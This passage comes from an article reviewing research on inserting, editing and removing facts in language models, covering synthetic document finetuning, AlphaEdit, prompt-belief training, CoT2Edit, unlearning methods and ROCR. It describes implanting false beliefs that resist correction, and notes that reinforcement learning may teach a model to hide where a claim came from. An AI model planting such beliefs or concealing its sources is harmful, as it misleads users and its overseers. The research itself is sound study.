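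| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 system prompts written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it changes short subject-object associations and these facts are detailed stories, so the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence edits. Adding more versions of each sentence did not consistently help.

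The tests of generality used tasks that involved the fact only indirectly. For the cake fact, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Models changed by SDF or by a prompt usually relied on the false fact, though less often when it was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely relied on it.

The scores leave out ambiguous answers, which can make an effect look more common than it is. If 25 of 100 answers fit the false fact, 5 fit the true one and 70 are ambiguous, the score is 83%, although only a quarter of the answers clearly relied on the false fact.

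After SDF on English documents, the models gave the false answer about as often on two-option multiple-choice questions as on open ones, and they also gave it in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. SDF worked poorly for the egregious facts on a harder test, in which the models read full descriptions of the true and false worlds and judged which was more likely.

Prompting and SDF differed most when someone challenged the fact. When told that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, prompted models often returned to the truth, while SDF models mostly kept the false answer. One SDF model maintained through four turns of debate that the Kansas amendment, which voters had rejected, had passed by 52% to 48%. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues put six facts into Qwen 3 32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, but the model switched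 between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

Detailed contrary evidence had a stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, SDF models often accepted it. Search results supporting the false account had a similar effect on the unedited model, so this reflects a general tendency to follow authoritative text in the prompt.

Slocum and colleagues labelled every training document as false material inserted to mislead a model, but these warnings weakened only the egregious facts. By contrast, a model trained on conversations that told it to pretend the fact was true did not give the false answer once that instruction was gone.

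### Signs of the false facts inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. They counted a method as successful on a fact if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original as false. Both SDF and prompting succeeded on most facts except the most egregious. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change.

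The result is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can accept both the old and new answers. Davidson and colleagues asked about each answer separately, whereas each statement given to the probe came from a multiple-choice question that listed both answers, so accepting one implied rejecting the other.

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted by SDF. The researchers trained probes specifically to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested each on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Detection does not show that the model rejected a fact, because the probes seem to have relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often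 than ordinary web pages do.

### The false law of gravity

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to $1/r^3$, where $r$ is the distance between them, instead of $1/r^2$ as in Newton's law. The model used the false law when solving physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

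The correct law, which appears in a huge number of physics texts, must therefore have survived in some form after training on 20 million tokens about an alternative. The model could have separate records for solving problems and for judging text, but the prompts could also explain the different responses. A physics problem only requires calculating a force and gives no hint that anything is wrong, whereas a request for a critique leads the model to look for an error, and the inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate.

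A useful control would be to have the model critique a text containing the correct law. If it also called the correct law false, it would be following the hint that the text contained an error. If it accepted the correct law and rejected the false one, the training would have changed how it solves problems much more than how it judges statements, as the AlphaEdit edits did to Qwen 2.5 7B.

The false law also conflicts with much else the model has learned. Under an inverse-cube force, a small disturbance could send a planet spiralling into the sun or drifting away. The false result of the Kansas vote contradicts far fewer facts. Across all 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question explained around 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures.

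### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF normally needs a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge.

Researchers put a fact in the system prompt, followed it with a document written as if the fact were true, and trained the model to predict the document. They used about 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts, and added ordinary conversations so the model would behave normally when the prompt contained no fact. They then tested the model on new facts. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's thinking.

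On simple questions, Qwen 3 8B met this standard 9% of the time before further training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. The test used new facts from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made it easier. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 76% on the researchers' own new facts and 60% on facts from two public datasets.

The belief was weaker when challenged. In conversations about 80 false facts, a user told the model twice that it was wrong. The untrained model kept to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models trained by SDF on a single fact held to it more often. The trained model also did poorly on facts dated after its knowledge cutoff, although these had been among the easiest to instill with ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no knowledge of its own about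 these events, so it attributes the claim to the prompt.

A larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, followed the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so most of its apparent belief was only following the prompt. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen 3 8B for relying on a fact without mentioning its source. This raised the share of conversations in which the model resisted correction to 55%, but they acknowledge that the training could have taught it to hide the source rather than believe the fact.

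They looked for signs of disbelief by translating the model's internal vectors into words and counting terms such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the prompt, the average count was 0.53 in the untrained model and 0.01 in the trained one. But training also reduced the count for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so some of the first drop may come from a general weakening of this signal.

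### Training a model to reason with edited facts

*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) presents CoT2Edit, a method that keeps new facts in a searchable store and trains the model to reason with whichever fact a search returns. The researchers first trained the model on worked examples, written by a language model, that went from an edited fact to an answer in several steps. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the required format.

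They tested Llama 3 8B, Falcon 3 10B and Qwen 3 14B. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. IKE also puts the new fact in the prompt but does not train the model.

| Test | AlphaEdit | IKE | CoT2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edited prompt | 92.4 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| CounterFact, paraphrase | 81.8 | 74.3 | 89.5 |
| MQuAKE, related questions | 73.6 | 65.4 | 92.0 |
| ZsRE, unrelated facts preserved | 30.7 | 100 | 73.1 |

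CoT2Edit's gains were small on the edited prompt but large on paraphrases and related questions. The CounterFact results are better evidence of transfer than the MQuAKE results, because some training examples came from MQuAKE. CoT2Edit's locality on ZsRE was much better than AlphaEdit's but well below IKE's.

Fu and colleagues also tested CoT2Edit on a task that was not in the training, changing the sentiment a model expresses about a topic. CoT2Edit scored 87% after 1,000 edits and 85% after 10,000, while AlphaEdit fell from 76% to 53%. However, they wrote a special instruction for this task, so the model had help applying its training.

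Without training, CoT2Edit scored only 55% on CounterFact's edited prompts. IKE scored 90% with an untrained model, so CoT2Edit's training probably taught the model, in part, to follow its own prompt format. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to apply facts it has never seen. But the new facts stay in the store, so the model still depends on the search to find the right one.

### Removing a fact in one form

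Unlearning aims to make a model lose knowledge, for example private information about a person. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested how far removal in one form carries over to others. They tried to remove what Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B knew about 200 famous people, using four common methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making texts about the person less probable.
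- Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but limits how hard the training pushes.
- Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the person with a refusal.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes refusals more probable and the original answers less probable.

They then tested the knowledge with four kinds of questions: fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice, open and spelling. The multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank ones. The spelling questions repeated the open questions but asked for the answer one character at a time, so the model had to use different tokens. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama 3 8B assigned to the right answer.

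| Method | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 37.5 |

Rejection tuning removed 58% of the original probability on open questions, the format used in its training, but only 6% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent worked about equally well on open questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much less well when the answer was an option letter or had to be spelled out. Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress particular tokens, or answers to particular kinds of question, more than the underlying knowledge.

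Gradient ascent removed 20% of the original score on multiple-choice questions, compared with 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts. Guessing explains some of this gap. Assuming the multiple-choice questions had four options, correcting for chance raises the 20% to 31%, which is still well below 49%.

The surviving answers may come from a separate store for each task. They could also come from a single weakened record that is still enough to pick an answer from a list but not to write it, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues' results on forgetting also suggest. Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone trying to keep the information private.

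Questions about people who were not targets show that some of the apparent forgetting was general damage. Rejection tuning reduced correct answers to open questions by 48% for people it was supposed to leave alone, nearly as much as for the targets. In Mistral 7B, NPO cut the probability of correctly spelled answers by 80% for the targets and 72% for the other people, so the model had mostly lost its ability to do the spelling task.

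In all these tests, the user can only ask plain questions and see the answers. Tougher tests might search automatically for prompts that bring the information back, or train the model briefly on related text and check whether its answers recover. Quick recovery would suggest that the unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

### Redirecting a name

Ye and colleagues propose Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR) to remove a model's knowledge of a person. It changes how the model represents the person's name instead of suppressing answers, because the name usually appears in every phrasing of a question about them. To remove knowledge of Stephen King, ROCR makes the model process his name as if it were another person's, such as Donald Trump's.

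The method edits one MLP layer. Let $h_f$ and $h_t$ be the model's average vectors for the two names at that layer, and $v_f$ the MLP's original output for King. The new output should be

$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

ROCR writes this value using AlphaEdit's projection $P$, which protects other keys. If $k_f$ is the key for King's name and $s = k_f^\top P k_f$, the edit makes a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the intended change, which is 90% when $s = 9$ but only half when $s = 1$. A name whose key lies mostly in protected directions is therefore harder to redirect.

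In Llama 3 8B, ROCR reduced the probability of right answers by 71% on open questions, 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 25% on multiple choice and 29% on spelling. It beat the other four methods on every type of question, and reduced right answers about other people by at most 8%. In Mistral 7B, NPO reduced right answers on fill-in-the-blank questions more than ROCR did, but it damaged answers about other people much more.

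ROCR's results still depend heavily on the form of the question. After redirection, Llama 3 8B gave the correct multiple-choice option a probability of 54%, so the method only partly achieves the independence from form that the paper's title calls for. ROCR also replaces knowledge with falsehoods. When asked for King's first novel, one redirected model named Trump's book *The Art of the Deal*. A question that never mentions King, such as who wrote *Carrie*, would probably not trigger the redirection, because the edit acts on his name.

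### Cost and side effects

The methods differ greatly in how much work each new fact requires.

| Method | For each new fact | Once per model |
|---|---|---|
| SDF | About $80 for 40,000 documents, plus a training run | Nothing |
| Sutradhar and Roger's method | A sentence in the prompt | Training on many facts |
| CoT2Edit | An entry in the store | Up to four hours of training |
| AlphaEdit | About 20 seconds | Collecting keys to protect |
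| ROCR | 21 seconds | Collecting keys to protect |

The AlphaEdit figure comes from Fu and colleagues' timing of ten edits to Llama 3 8B. At these rates, documents for 1,000 facts would cost $80,000, while AlphaEdit would take less than six hours. SDF can be cheaper. Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 documents were enough for direct questions about the more plausible facts, and a cheaper model could write 40,000 documents for about $16. The unlearning methods fall between the two. DPO, for example, takes up to 40 minutes per person on one GPU.

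SDF can make a model bring up the implanted fact where it isn't relevant. In one example, a model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The tag and the ordinary web pages made this less common but did not eliminate it.

Training on false documents can also make a model more likely to accept other false claims. Sutradhar and Roger asked versions of Qwen 3 8B whether invented things, such as the Ondari River, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 1%, while models trained by SDF on one fact gave it 34%. Their own method raised it only to 12%. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed about the same after either kind of training, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

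Standard benchmarks can miss damage from unlearning too. Rejection tuning and DPO barely affected Llama 3 8B's scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but clearly lowered its score on TriviaQA, where it had to write the answers.

AlphaEdit's side effects build up over thousands of edits. The SDF experiments put at most 40 facts into one model, so they can't show whether SDF would hold up better at that scale.
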